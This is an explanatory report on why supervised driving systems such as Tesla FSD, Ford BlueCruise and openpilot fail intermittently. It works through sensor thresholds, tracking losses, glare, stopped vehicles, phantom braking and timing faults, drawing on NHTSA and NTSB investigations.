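# Intermittent Failures in Supervised Driving Systems: Causes, Investigation and the Limits of Driver Supervision

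## How supervised driving systems work and what an intermittent failure is

A supervised driving system is a feature that steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the best known; General Motors and Ford sell others. These systems can drive well for thousands of miles and then make a serious error. An intermittent failure is an error that appears on one occasion but not on others that look the same to the observer. Such failures are hard to investigate because the usual way to find a defect is to reproduce the failure.

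In *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (2026), an essay in *The Atlantic*, Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving-car division, describes what may be an intermittent failure. One Sunday in the autumn of 2025, he was driving his children through residential streets in the San Francisco Bay Area with FSD engaged in his Tesla Model X. The family had taken the route hundreds of times. During a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over. The car hit a concrete wall and was wrecked. Krikorian suffered a concussion, but his children were unhurt. By his account, FSD had driven flawlessly for three years before the crash.

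Krikorian does not know what the system was doing in those seconds, and he does not claim that it caused the crash. His memory is hazy, and part of the account comes from a son who was in the back seat. His own turn of the wheel was also part of the sequence of events. The essay therefore cannot establish a defect, but it is a fairly good example of how investigations often start, with a long record of good performance and a poor memory of what happened in a few seconds.

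### Who watches the road

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sets out the usual scale for classifying these systems, which has six levels, from 0 to 5. The important distinction for this report is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 1 feature steers or controls speed. A Level 2 feature does both, but according to a chart from SAE (2021), the driver must "constantly supervise" it and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires. A Level 3 feature does all the driving under limited conditions, and the person in the driver's seat must drive when the feature requests it. Features at Levels 4 and 5 make no such request. PAVE's handout on the same scale, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says that a person using a Level 2 feature is driving, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

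SAE automation levels apply to the feature engaged at a given moment, not to the whole car. One vehicle may offer several features at different levels, so an investigator needs to establish which was on before judging what the driver should have done. SAE also assigns roles according to how the feature is designed, regardless of how the person behaves. In SAE's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road with adaptive cruise control engaged still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

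None of this settles who is legally liable. Krikorian recalls that prosecutors used a Tesla's logs against its driver after a 2019 crash in California that killed two people, while a Florida jury in 2025 found Tesla partly liable for a death and awarded the plaintiffs $243 million.

The main Level 2 products on the American market in late 2026 differ in where they work and in what the driver's hands must do. FSD handles city streets as well as highways. GM has sold Super Cruise since 2017. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads but not their eyes off the road (St. John and Householder, 2026, *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*). Ford's BlueCruise is also hands-free and is built mainly for highways. According to Levin, in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD*, FSD has had no real competitor in door-to-door driving, but BMW and Rivian plan rival systems for 2027, and Ford has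 announced a new BlueCruise that should eventually drive door to door. Mercedes-Benz's door-to-door system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is due in the spring of 2027. Mercedes classes it as Level 2, and drivers must keep their hands on the wheel (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*).

Whether a system is "hands-free" therefore has little bearing on whether the driver must supervise it. GM plans an "eyes-off" version of Super Cruise for 2028, which would be a different kind of product because a driver who is allowed to look away is no longer supervising.

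### One driving cycle

The software repeats the same job many times a second, whatever the brand. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph towards a parked van, and a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it.

The cycle begins with the sensors. All these cars have cameras, and some add radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second gives the software a new image of the street about every 45 centimetres at this speed. Each image is imperfect because sensors have noise, limited resolution and a limited field of view.

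Perception software then turns the pictures into a description of the scene that includes lane edges, a van and perhaps a person. It usually gives each object a confidence score. A leg showing beneath the van's bumper may score too low to count as a pedestrian.

Tracking links these descriptions over time. The software can estimate where a pedestrian is from one picture, but it needs several to estimate her speed and direction. Tracking also keeps an object in memory while something briefly hides it. Many trackers wait for a few consistent detections before they accept a new object, which keeps the car from braking for a reflection but delays its response to a real object by a fraction of a second. The car's behavior therefore depends partly on what its cameras recorded moments earlier, so it can differ between two approaches to the same van even when the current pictures nearly match.

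The next steps are prediction and planning. The software estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, compares possible paths and speeds for the car, and selects one. Control software converts the selected path into steering, braking and acceleration, checks how the car moved, and corrects any deviation. The cycle then repeats.

An error can enter at any of these stages and pass through later stages that work as intended. If perception misses the pedestrian, the planner may produce a path that would be excellent if the road were empty. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that perception may fail while the planning downstream still looks reasonable. An investigator can therefore infer little from a strange manoeuvre alone about which part of the software went wrong.

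### Separate modules or one network

Engineers can build the cycle as a chain of modules, one for each stage, or train a single neural network to turn camera images into driving actions. The second approach is called "end-to-end".

In a modular system, the stages pass one another readable data: a list of objects, their estimated speeds, their predicted paths and the path chosen for the car. An investigator can use those records, if the maker has saved them, to work backwards from a swerve. If the object list contains a pedestrian but the chosen path runs through her, the problem lies in prediction or planning. If she is missing from the list, the investigator looks at perception, tracking or the cameras. The weakness of this design is that each handover discards information, so a faint sign of a person may fall below a threshold and never reach the planner.

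An end-to-end network learns by adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs resemble examples of good driving. This training does not require it to produce an object list as an intermediate step. The investigator has the input images, the output steering and speed, and a very large set of unlabelled numbers between them. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as a factual black box for engineers, because it is hard to say why a given input led to a given output. Investigators can still run experiments. If a car swerved unexpectedly, for example, they can remove a shadow from the recorded images and run the network again to see whether the swerve disappears.

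The difference between modular and end-to-end systems is less clear in actual cars. A modular system's perception module is normally a trained network too, so investigators can see from its object list that it missed a pedestrian, but not why. An end-to-end system may have extra outputs that draw nearby cars on the driver's screen, but those drawings may not match what determined the steering. Product names are little help in telling the designs apart. For example, Ford and Rivian both use the term "large driving model", which doesn't specify how much of the cycle one network covers.

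Returning to modules and hand-written rules would not eliminate intermittent failures either. Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty in showing these systems to be safe comes from operating in an open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation, and that conventional software faces the same difficulty. That seems right. A modular design makes errors easier to locate, which is valuable, but it does not necessarily make them rarer.

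### Faults, failures and triggering conditions

Investigators need to distinguish a "fault" from a "failure" because a car may have a fault for years without failing, but people often use the words interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard distinction.

A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error inside the system. For example, a perception network may have learned to recognise trailers poorly when they are white and the sky behind them is bright. This fault is present on every trip, even when no trailer appears, but Avižienis and colleagues call it dormant until something activates it. An active fault produces an *error*, a wrong internal state such as an object list that omits the trailer.

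A *failure* occurs when the system does not do what it should, for example when the car does not brake for the trailer. Many errors never cause a failure, since the trailer may reappear in the next picture or the car may be turning off the road anyway. Counts of failures can therefore understate how often the software is wrong.

A *triggering condition* is the circumstance that turns the latent weakness into a failure, such as a low sun at an angle that washes out the trailer's edge. The term comes from ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes it as a condition of the driving scenario that initiates a system reaction, possibly leading to a hazardous event. The idea also extends to conditions inside the machine, such as a hot or overloaded processor.

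ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards caused by inadequate specifications or performance, and leaves those caused by malfunctioning electronics to a separate standard, ISO 26262. Avižienis and colleagues use "fault" broadly enough to include both kinds of cause. A workshop can therefore test every camera, cable and computer in a car and find nothing broken without ruling out a defect in how the car drives.

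A *silent failure* is an error that the system does not detect, so the driver gets no warning. For example, the car may continue towards a trailer at a steady 60 mph while the display looks normal. Wang and colleagues count a failure as silent when the system misses a hazard, or plans a path that conflicts with it, and issues no takeover request. They think such failures are probably more common in Level 2 cars than failures with a warning.

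The *operating domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light for which the maker designed the system. A highway-only feature leaves its domain when the highway ends at traffic lights. The limits of FSD's domain are harder to identify. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the owner's manual, lists situations in which the driver may need to act, including construction zones, debris, multi-lane turns and sharply curved roads. It adds that rain, fog, low light or direct sun can significantly degrade performance. But the manual describes its list as only a fraction of the possible scenarios, and warns that the car "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal and straightforward".

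An *intervention* occurs when the driver takes control from an engaged system, for example by braking for the trailer before the car does. Interventions prevent crashes, but they also prevent anyone from observing what the system would have done, such as whether the car would have braked half a second later.

### What "non-repeatable" can mean

Independent testers have also encountered intermittent failures. AMCI Testing (2024), an automotive research firm, reported after a 1,000-mile evaluation that FSD might handle a scenario many times, often at the same intersection, and then "inexplicably fail the next time". Its director guessed that the cause might be too little computing power, calculations falling behind, or some small detail in how the car read its surroundings, but said it was impossible to know. His guesses involve quite different mechanisms, and the term "non-repeatable" covers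 failures from at least three mechanisms.

The simplest explanation is that a hidden condition has not recurred. The software may respond the same way every time the condition is present, but nobody has yet identified the condition, so return visits to the intersection don't recreate it. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive in this way, becoming active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside input that can be very difficult to reproduce. The condition might be the sun's angle, a wet patch of road or the temperature of a chip. It might also be the software version, since carmakers change the code during a car's life; AMCI encountered two versions during a single evaluation. The investigator's work is then mostly to compare the drive that failed with similar drives that did not, looking for what was present only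 in the failed drive.

A system can also be sensitive to differences too small for anyone to notice. The cameras never record identical pictures on two passes through an intersection, because the car may be ten centimetres further left or a cloud may have moved. These differences usually don't matter, but Nolte and colleagues point out that the strongly nonlinear models in these systems can change their output significantly after only a slight change of input. A threshold makes this worse, because if the software accepts objects only at a confidence of 0.50 or higher, it will detect a pedestrian who scores 0.51 on Monday but miss the same pedestrian at 0.49 on Tuesday. Searching for a single cause specific to Tuesday is then likely to mislead, since many trivial differences could have changed the result. A better experiment is to alter the recorded drive slightly in many ways and measure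 what share of the altered versions end in failure.

Finally, the software itself may give different outputs from identical recordings and an identical starting state. Some algorithms use random numbers. Parallel processors may also finish their tasks in a different order from one run to the next, so the planner sometimes receives the newest picture and sometimes the previous one. To test for this, the investigator has to run one unaltered recording many times on the same hardware and software. A few clean runs are weak evidence that the fault is absent. If it occurs in one run out of a hundred on average, and the runs are independent, the chance that a hundred runs will all be clean is still more than one in three.

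These mechanisms can occur together, and the distinction between the first and the last depends on what was recorded. For example, a processor may fall behind when it is busy. An engineer with a log of its workload can identify that hidden condition and recreate the delay, but without the log the delay looks random, and replaying the camera images on an idle laboratory computer may never reproduce it.

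## Failures set off by the road scene

Low sun, a shadow or a car stopped in an unusual place can change the camera images slightly and cause a large change in how the car drives. This happens because the software makes several yes-or-no decisions between receiving the images and applying the brakes, and a small difference can reverse any of them. Engineers include these decisions because a car that reacted to every faint signal would brake constantly.

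### How a faint signal becomes a missed stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph on a highway and another car has stopped in its lane 150 metres ahead. The numbers that follow are illustrative, but the sequence is typical of a modular system.

A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 50-degree field of view shows a distant stopped car as a patch about 25 pixels across. Perception software gives the patch a confidence score of 0.52 for "vehicle". The threshold for accepting an object is 0.50, so the software adds the car to its object list. Then low sun washes out the edge of the car's roof, the score falls to 0.48, and the software removes the car from the list, although a person comparing the two images would probably see the same car in both.

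Missing a car in one picture does no harm, because the tracker still holds that car in memory. After a set number of misses in a row, say five, it drops the track so that the system doesn't keep braking for objects that have already moved away. Five pictures take a sixth of a second, and starting a new track takes a little longer once the score recovers.

The planner begins to brake when the tracks show a stopped car in the lane, and otherwise holds 70 mph. Braking evenly to a stop within 150 metres takes a deceleration of about 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary. If the track is missing for the first two seconds, the car covers 63 metres and must then brake hard, at 5.6. After three seconds it needs 8.7, close to the limit of tyres on a dry road. A drop of 0.04 in one score can therefore keep the car from stopping in time if it lasts. If it lasts only half a second,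 the driver may notice only slightly late braking.

An end-to-end network may have learned its own sharp boundaries between slowing down and continuing, which are harder to find because no one wrote them into the code.

### The lost track in Tempe

The best-known tracking failure occurred in an Uber test car with an experimental automated driving system. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order recalls.

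According to Fortune (2019), investigators found that the Uber car's radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, before she had entered the car's lane, and that the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next five seconds the label alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The software used the label to predict her path. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel in the same direction as the Uber car, in the neighbouring lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. Neither assumption was right for Herzberg, who was walking across the road.

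The software also treated her as a new object each time the label changed, and so discarded her earlier positions. Speed is hard to estimate from positions measured over a very short time. As a rough calculation, suppose each measurement of a pedestrian's position is wrong by about 30 centimetres. Two measurements a second apart give her speed to within about 0.4 metres per second, which is enough to show that she is walking. If they are only a tenth of a second apart, the error is about 4 metres per second, three times a normal walking pace. Real trackers do better by combining many measurements, but this also takes time, and a tracker that keeps restarting may never have long enough to recognise that someone is crossing.

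About 1.5 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, the system planned to swerve around her, treating her as a stationary obstacle. Moments later it identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned that plan, according to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The full sequence of labels and predicted paths is the useful record, because the sensors did detect the pedestrian, and an investigator who checked only that might have looked no further at perception. Fortune also quotes the finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so where she crossed was part of the triggering condition. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so the scene was unusual only relative to what the developers had allowed for.

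### Small image changes and rare scenes

Shifting an object in a picture by as little as one pixel can change an image-recognition network's output, as Azulay and Weiss showed in *Why Do Deep Convolutional Networks Generalize So Poorly to Small Image Transformations?* (2019). Such networks shrink a picture in stages, usually keeping only some of the values at each stage, so a small shift changes which values are kept. Engineers often respond by training on many shifted copies of each picture, but Azulay and Weiss found that this helps mainly with images that resemble the training set.

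*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) still lists inconsistent behavior on similar inputs and unpredictable reactions to new events as limitations of the machine-learned software in automated vehicles.

These two weaknesses probably reinforce each other. Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error, so a scene that supplies one example in a million has almost no influence unless engineers give it more weight. The network may still handle it correctly if it resembles a common scene. But an overturned truck seen from below doesn't look much like a truck in normal traffic, and its score may well sit just above the threshold, where a shadow or a one-pixel shift is enough to change the result.

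The safety standard ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Patel and colleagues explain that the goal is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers have to discover the unknown ones by driving or by simulating many varied scenes, and customers will be the first to encounter some of them.

Many difficult scenes are common, however. AAA (2025), the American motoring association, tested driver-assistance systems in heavy traffic, driving each car 342 miles on average. Its testers recorded a notable event every 3.2 miles, and drivers had to intervene in 85% of these events. The most frequent type, once every 8.6 miles, was an inadequate response to a vehicle cutting in ahead. A cut-in leaves the software little time to detect that a car from the next lane is now in the way, but late prediction or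 cautious braking limits could produce the same behavior. An event count does not show which of these was the cause. A weakness that appears every few miles is easier to study than one that appears only after the system has handled a scene hundreds of times.

### Why misses come together

Missing an object in one image rarely matters, so a serious failure usually requires several misses in a row. The chance of that depends mostly on whether the misses share a cause.

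If the confidence scores for a stopped car follow a bell curve with an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold of 0.50 is 2.4 standard deviations below the average. The system would then miss the car in about 0.8% of pictures, or roughly once every four seconds at 30 pictures a second.

If misses were independent from one picture to the next, the chance of missing the car in five pictures in a row would be 0.0082 to the fifth power, or about 4 in 100 billion. A camera would have to film stopped cars continuously for about 29 years, on average, before the tracker dropped one. An engineer who made this calculation could easily decide that the failure was too rare to worry about.

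But pictures taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same road under the same sun through the same lens. In the extreme case, glare moves all five scores together, so if the system misses the car in one picture, it misses it in all five. The chance of five misses is then the same as the chance of one, about 0.8%. That is some 200 million times higher than if the pictures were independent, even though the overall share of pictures in which the system misses the car is the same.

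A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose glare occurs on one approach in 200 and lowers the average score to 0.45. The software then misses the car in 84% of pictures. Even if the remaining variation is independent, the chance that it misses the car in five given pictures in a row is 42%. If we count one group of five pictures from each approach, with or without glare, the tracker would drop the car about once in 475 approaches. The overall share of missed pictures rises only from 0.8% to 1.2%, so a test that reported average accuracy would barely reveal the danger. A driver who made 500 such approaches would still have about one chance in three of never meeting the failure.

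A system can therefore succeed many times in a row and then fail suddenly from a shared cause. A thousand trips without a failure on the same commute may amount to very few independent tests if the driver always leaves at the same time and the sun is always behind the car. They provide little evidence of how the system will perform during the week in October when the sun is low and straight ahead. If the shared cause is specific to a place, the failure may recur there, as in the red-light incidents at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, reported in Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3*.

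The same reasoning applies to backup sensors. If a radar missed the stopped car on one approach in ten, for reasons unrelated to the sun, the radar and the camera would both miss it about once in 4,750 approaches. A second camera next to the first would help much less, because the glare would affect both cameras.

### Glare, fog and the federal investigation of FSD

The largest public investigation of scene-related failures concerns FSD in poor visibility. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US road-safety regulator and can order recalls. In October 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million Teslas. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

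The alleged defect lies in degradation detection, the function that should detect when the camera images are too poor to rely on and warn the driver. This is difficult because an empty object list may mean that the road is clear or that the images don't show what is on it. The software has to distinguish these cases using the same degraded images, for example by checking whether lane markings and distant edges are as sharp as they should be. Glare can therefore hide both a car and the evidence that something is wrong, so the driver gets no warning.

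NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, reported that in the crashes reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

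The fatal crash took place in sun glare on 28 November 2023, on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix in Arizona. Johna Story, 71, had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident when a Model Y with FSD engaged hit her at high speed. IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reported in June 2026 that Tesla had settled with her family. Sun glare can dazzle a driver as well as a camera, so the driver may be least able to help when help is most needed.

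Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report of that crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. This is evidence that better detection could change some outcomes, but an earlier warning might have affected a crash without preventing it. The analysis did not identify a possible effect on the other six incidents.

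In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also announced a more fundamental improvement called "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The phrase presumably means that the network receives the sensor's raw light readings instead of a picture processed for human eyes. That could help a good deal where the sensor recorded detail in a bright area but processing turned the area plain white. It could not recover detail where the sensor was saturated, and it would do less against fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens. Photon-counting may be separate from the update in the three-of-nine analysis, since NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) lists it alongside another capability, the "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

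NHTSA remains unconvinced that the updates have solved the problem. In its companion document of the same title (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, it raised concerns about the degradation detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents. Judging by *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a machine-written column on the Chinese site Sina, the investigation still seemed to be open on 5 December 2026, and no finding of a defect had emerged.

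Nine crashes with such similar patterns are fairly good evidence of a common weakness. They don't show how often it leads to a crash, because nobody has published the number of drives in which FSD handled glare or fog successfully. The crash count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with the system engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

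### Vehicles that have stopped in the lane

A stationary vehicle on a fast road is hard for a driving system to recognise, even in clear weather. A car travelling at 70 mph has to start braking well over 100 metres away, when the obstacle fills only a small part of the camera image. Radar measures distance and relative speed well, but it also picks up echoes from stationary objects such as bridges, signs and barriers, and a radar with coarse vertical resolution may confuse an overhead sign with a car beneath it. Designers who want to avoid needless emergency stops therefore have a strong reason to make the system cautious about braking for distant stationary objects.

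According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), BlueCruise manages speed with an adaptive cruise control that uses both cameras and radar. Ford designed it to ignore reported stationary objects when the car approaches at 62 mph or more, because detections at long range may be false. NHTSA opened its investigation after two BlueCruise cars hit stationary vehicles at night, at over 70 mph, killing three people. Neither BlueCruise nor the separate collision-avoidance system slowed either car, and neither driver braked or steered away. The NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes.

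To a driver, a limit like this can look like an intermittent failure. The car stops reliably behind a queue at 55 mph, perhaps dozens of times, and then fails to slow for a stopped car at 70. The software is behaving consistently, but the driver can't see that the outcome depends on approach speed. An investigator who tries to reproduce the failure at a cautious 50 mph will therefore see the car stop, and may wrongly conclude that there is no problem. NHTSA also found a trend in reports that didn't involve a crash. Owners said that cruise control had failed to respond to stopped or slow vehicles and that they had to brake hard themselves.

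In September 2026, NHTSA opened PE26007, another investigation into crashes of this type. It concerns openpilot, comma.ai's open-source software, which runs on a device owners install in their cars. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the case covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four injured a total of 11 others. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

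"Detected or responded to" covers two different problems. Warnings on comma.ai's website, quoted in IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), allow for both. The company cautions that a stationary vehicle in the lane may affect openpilot's cruise control, and that openpilot limits how hard it can brake, by design. A car might therefore detect the obstacle and still hit it because the permitted braking was too weak. Records of detected objects and braking commands could show which problem occurred.

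Owners can also install modified versions of the software. One of the fatal crashes appears to involve a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana in February 2026. The car was running FrogPilot, a third-party version of openpilot, when it hit a parked police car that had its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back seat died. Until investigators know which code each car was running, the five similar crashes are weaker evidence of a single flaw than they appear.

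The Ford and Tesla cases also bear on the dispute over whether cameras alone are enough. Glare and fog affect radar much less than cameras, so radar should remove some of the shared causes of failure in the NHTSA investigation of FSD. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that conflicting sensor readings confuse the software, so that adding sensors creates more risk than it removes, as 试驾备忘录 reports. The BlueCruise crashes give his argument some support, since Ford had radar but chose to ignore certain detections because too many might be false. However, the crashes do not show that the cars would have done better without radar, and the benefit of a second sensor depends on how the software handles conflicting readings.

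### Braking for objects that are not there

The opposite error, phantom braking, comes from the same thresholds. A car slows sharply for no visible reason. Suppose a dark shadow on the road gets an average confidence score of 0.35 as an obstacle, with the same standard deviation of 0.05. With the threshold at 0.50, the software detects the shadow as an obstacle in about 0.1% of pictures. If engineers lower the threshold to 0.45, the share of pictures in which the software misses the real stopped car falls from 0.8% to 0.03%, but false detections of the shadow rise to 2.3%. Without better pictures or a better network, engineers can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

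NHTSA investigated phantom braking in about 695,000 Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The investigation included FSD, Autopilot (Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system) and Tesla's adaptive cruise control. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counted 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates and found no crashes among them. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not leave their lanes or stop completely.

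Some of Tesla's data showed behavior that "aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. The change may have contributed, because radar would not register a shadow as an obstacle, but the timing alone cannot prove it. Complaints also tended to rise around recalls and news coverage, so their number partly reflects public attention. Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports later dropped to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

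NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect. That seems reasonable for this set of incidents, though sudden braking can cause harm. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* concerns two cars that stopped completely on freeways before the impacts. The complaints to NHTSA described brief slowing, so the full stops may have a different cause.

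Less phantom braking is also an ambiguous sign of progress, because it could result from better perception or from a higher threshold that makes the software miss more real obstacles. Anyone judging an update would need the rates of both phantom braking and missed obstacles for the same software version, measured on the same roads and in the same light.

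## Failures that arise inside the software and hardware

A car can also fail when the road is clear and its cameras work well, if a message between its computers arrives late or a chip starts up in the wrong state. A photograph of the scene would show nothing unusual, so the investigator has to check the car's records of timing, temperature and communications, and sometimes what the car was doing before the trip began.

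Public evidence about these causes is uneven. Some recall filings describe them in production cars, but mostly in functions other than driver assistance. Open-source projects publish their bugs, and a few engineers have talked about the problem. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries. One tester described critical failures that appear only occasionally and are hard to reproduce even under identical conditions. The interviewees offered no effective general solution. The interviews confirm that professional test teams encounter such failures too, but nine interviews are too few to show how common they are.

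### Conflicts between features

The best-documented case in cars with a supervised driving system began while the cars were parked. On 23 October 2021, Tesla released a new software version to drivers testing FSD, and 11,704 cars ran it. The next morning, owners began reporting false collision warnings and false emergency braking.

Tesla's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). One of the car's two chips could go into a low-power sleep during Sentry Mode, a security feature for parked cars, or during a similar standby mode. When the car woke, the new software broke the communication between the chips. The neural networks that processed video on the affected chip then ran less regularly than they should have, and the software sometimes calculated negative speeds for nearby vehicles.

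The filing does not explain how irregular timing produces a negative speed, but a missed picture is one possible cause. Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, and its software assumes that pictures are a thirtieth of a second apart. The gap shrinks by 67 centimetres between pictures. If the software misses a picture without registering the loss, the gap appears to shrink by 1.33 metres in a thirtieth of a second, or 40 metres per second. The software then subtracts the car's own speed and calculates that the van is moving towards the car at 20 metres per second.

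The braking must have seemed random to owners, since it depended on how they had parked. Once Tesla's engineers knew the sequence, they could reproduce the fault reliably, and did so by the evening of the first reports. A test drive in a freshly restarted car could easily have missed it. The case is only indirect evidence about FSD, because the fault appeared in collision warning and emergency braking, and the filing does not mention errors in FSD's steering or speed control. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

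Features can also conflict because they share the brakes. In 2025, a faulty software change in some Volvo hybrids and electric cars could leave the driver with no brakes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), this could happen after the driver had coasted downhill for at least 90 seconds without touching the brake pedal, in a mode that uses the electric motor to slow the car. A technician who braked once a minute would therefore not have triggered the fault. Volvo received its first report on 13 May and reproduced the fault on 11 June. The fault did not involve driver assistance, but it shows how specific the conditions that trigger an internal failure can be.

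An investigator can check for a conflict by comparing the commands each feature issued with the command the car carried out, then repeating the full sequence, including the parking, with one feature turned off. If the failure occurs only when both features are on, their interaction is the likely cause.

### Late and reordered messages

In a modular system, perception sends its object list to the planner as a stream of messages. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which modules publish messages and others subscribe to them, so that no module has to stop and wait. This keeps the car responsive, but the planner may be working from an old list. At 70 mph, a list that is 200 milliseconds old places a stopped car about six metres further away than it is. If two position reports arrive in the wrong order, a car that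 is getting closer can appear to be moving away.

Programmers guard against outdated data by putting a timestamp on each message and discarding those that are too old, but this check can itself have a bug. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from open-source software. The code detected that a perception message was out of date, but cleared the data from a different source and kept the old message. The bug had no effect until a message was late, so a test with normal timing would not have revealed it.

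A *race condition* is a related fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. In February 2026, Ford recalled 4.38 million vehicles because of a race condition in the module that controls a trailer's lights and, in some versions, its brakes. If the operations finished in the wrong order while the module was powering up, it stayed on but could not communicate with the vehicle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V104* (2026), Ford describes the failure as appearing randomly at the start of a drive. Ford had found 405 warranty claims that might be related, about one for every 10,800 vehicles, so a dealer who restarted one truck a few times would probably not have seen the failure. The recall is good evidence that race conditions reach production vehicles, though again it did not involve driver assistance.

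A timing fault leaves an unusual gap between when a sensor recorded something and when the planner used it. To confirm the cause, an engineer can replay the drive with and without the suspected delay. Shin proposes a systematic version of this test that would alter messages for a set period, for example by deleting an obstacle between the second and third seconds of a simulated drive. The proposal includes a useful distinction between faults that only change the steering or throttle and faults that also break a safety rule. Many late messages may change the steering or throttle without breaking a safety rule.

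Small delays are also hard to trace because the car's actions change what its sensors record next. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) notes that each module may run hundreds or thousands of times in a single scenario, with this feedback present throughout. If a late message delays braking by a tenth of a second, every later sensor reading is different. The investigator therefore needs to find the earliest abnormal entry in the log, which may be much less obvious than those that follow.

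### Calculations that vary with their order

Computers store most measurements as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 plus 1 gives 16,777,216, because there is no room for the last digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. A neural network adds up a huge number of products for each picture. A parallel processor may add them in whatever order its parts finish, so two runs on the same picture can give slightly different results.

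Changing the order of calculations usually changes the confidence score very little. The distant stopped car in the earlier example had an average score of 0.62, and the threshold was 0.50. If the scores from two runs differ by 0.0000001, they will fall on opposite sides of the threshold about once in 200 hours of filming such a car. A 16-bit format keeps only about three digits, so the difference could be 0.0005, and the runs would then disagree every two or three minutes. Each disagreement would normally affect only one picture, which the tracker can tolerate. Calculation order is therefore a weak explanation for a crash unless something else has already pushed the score close to the threshold.

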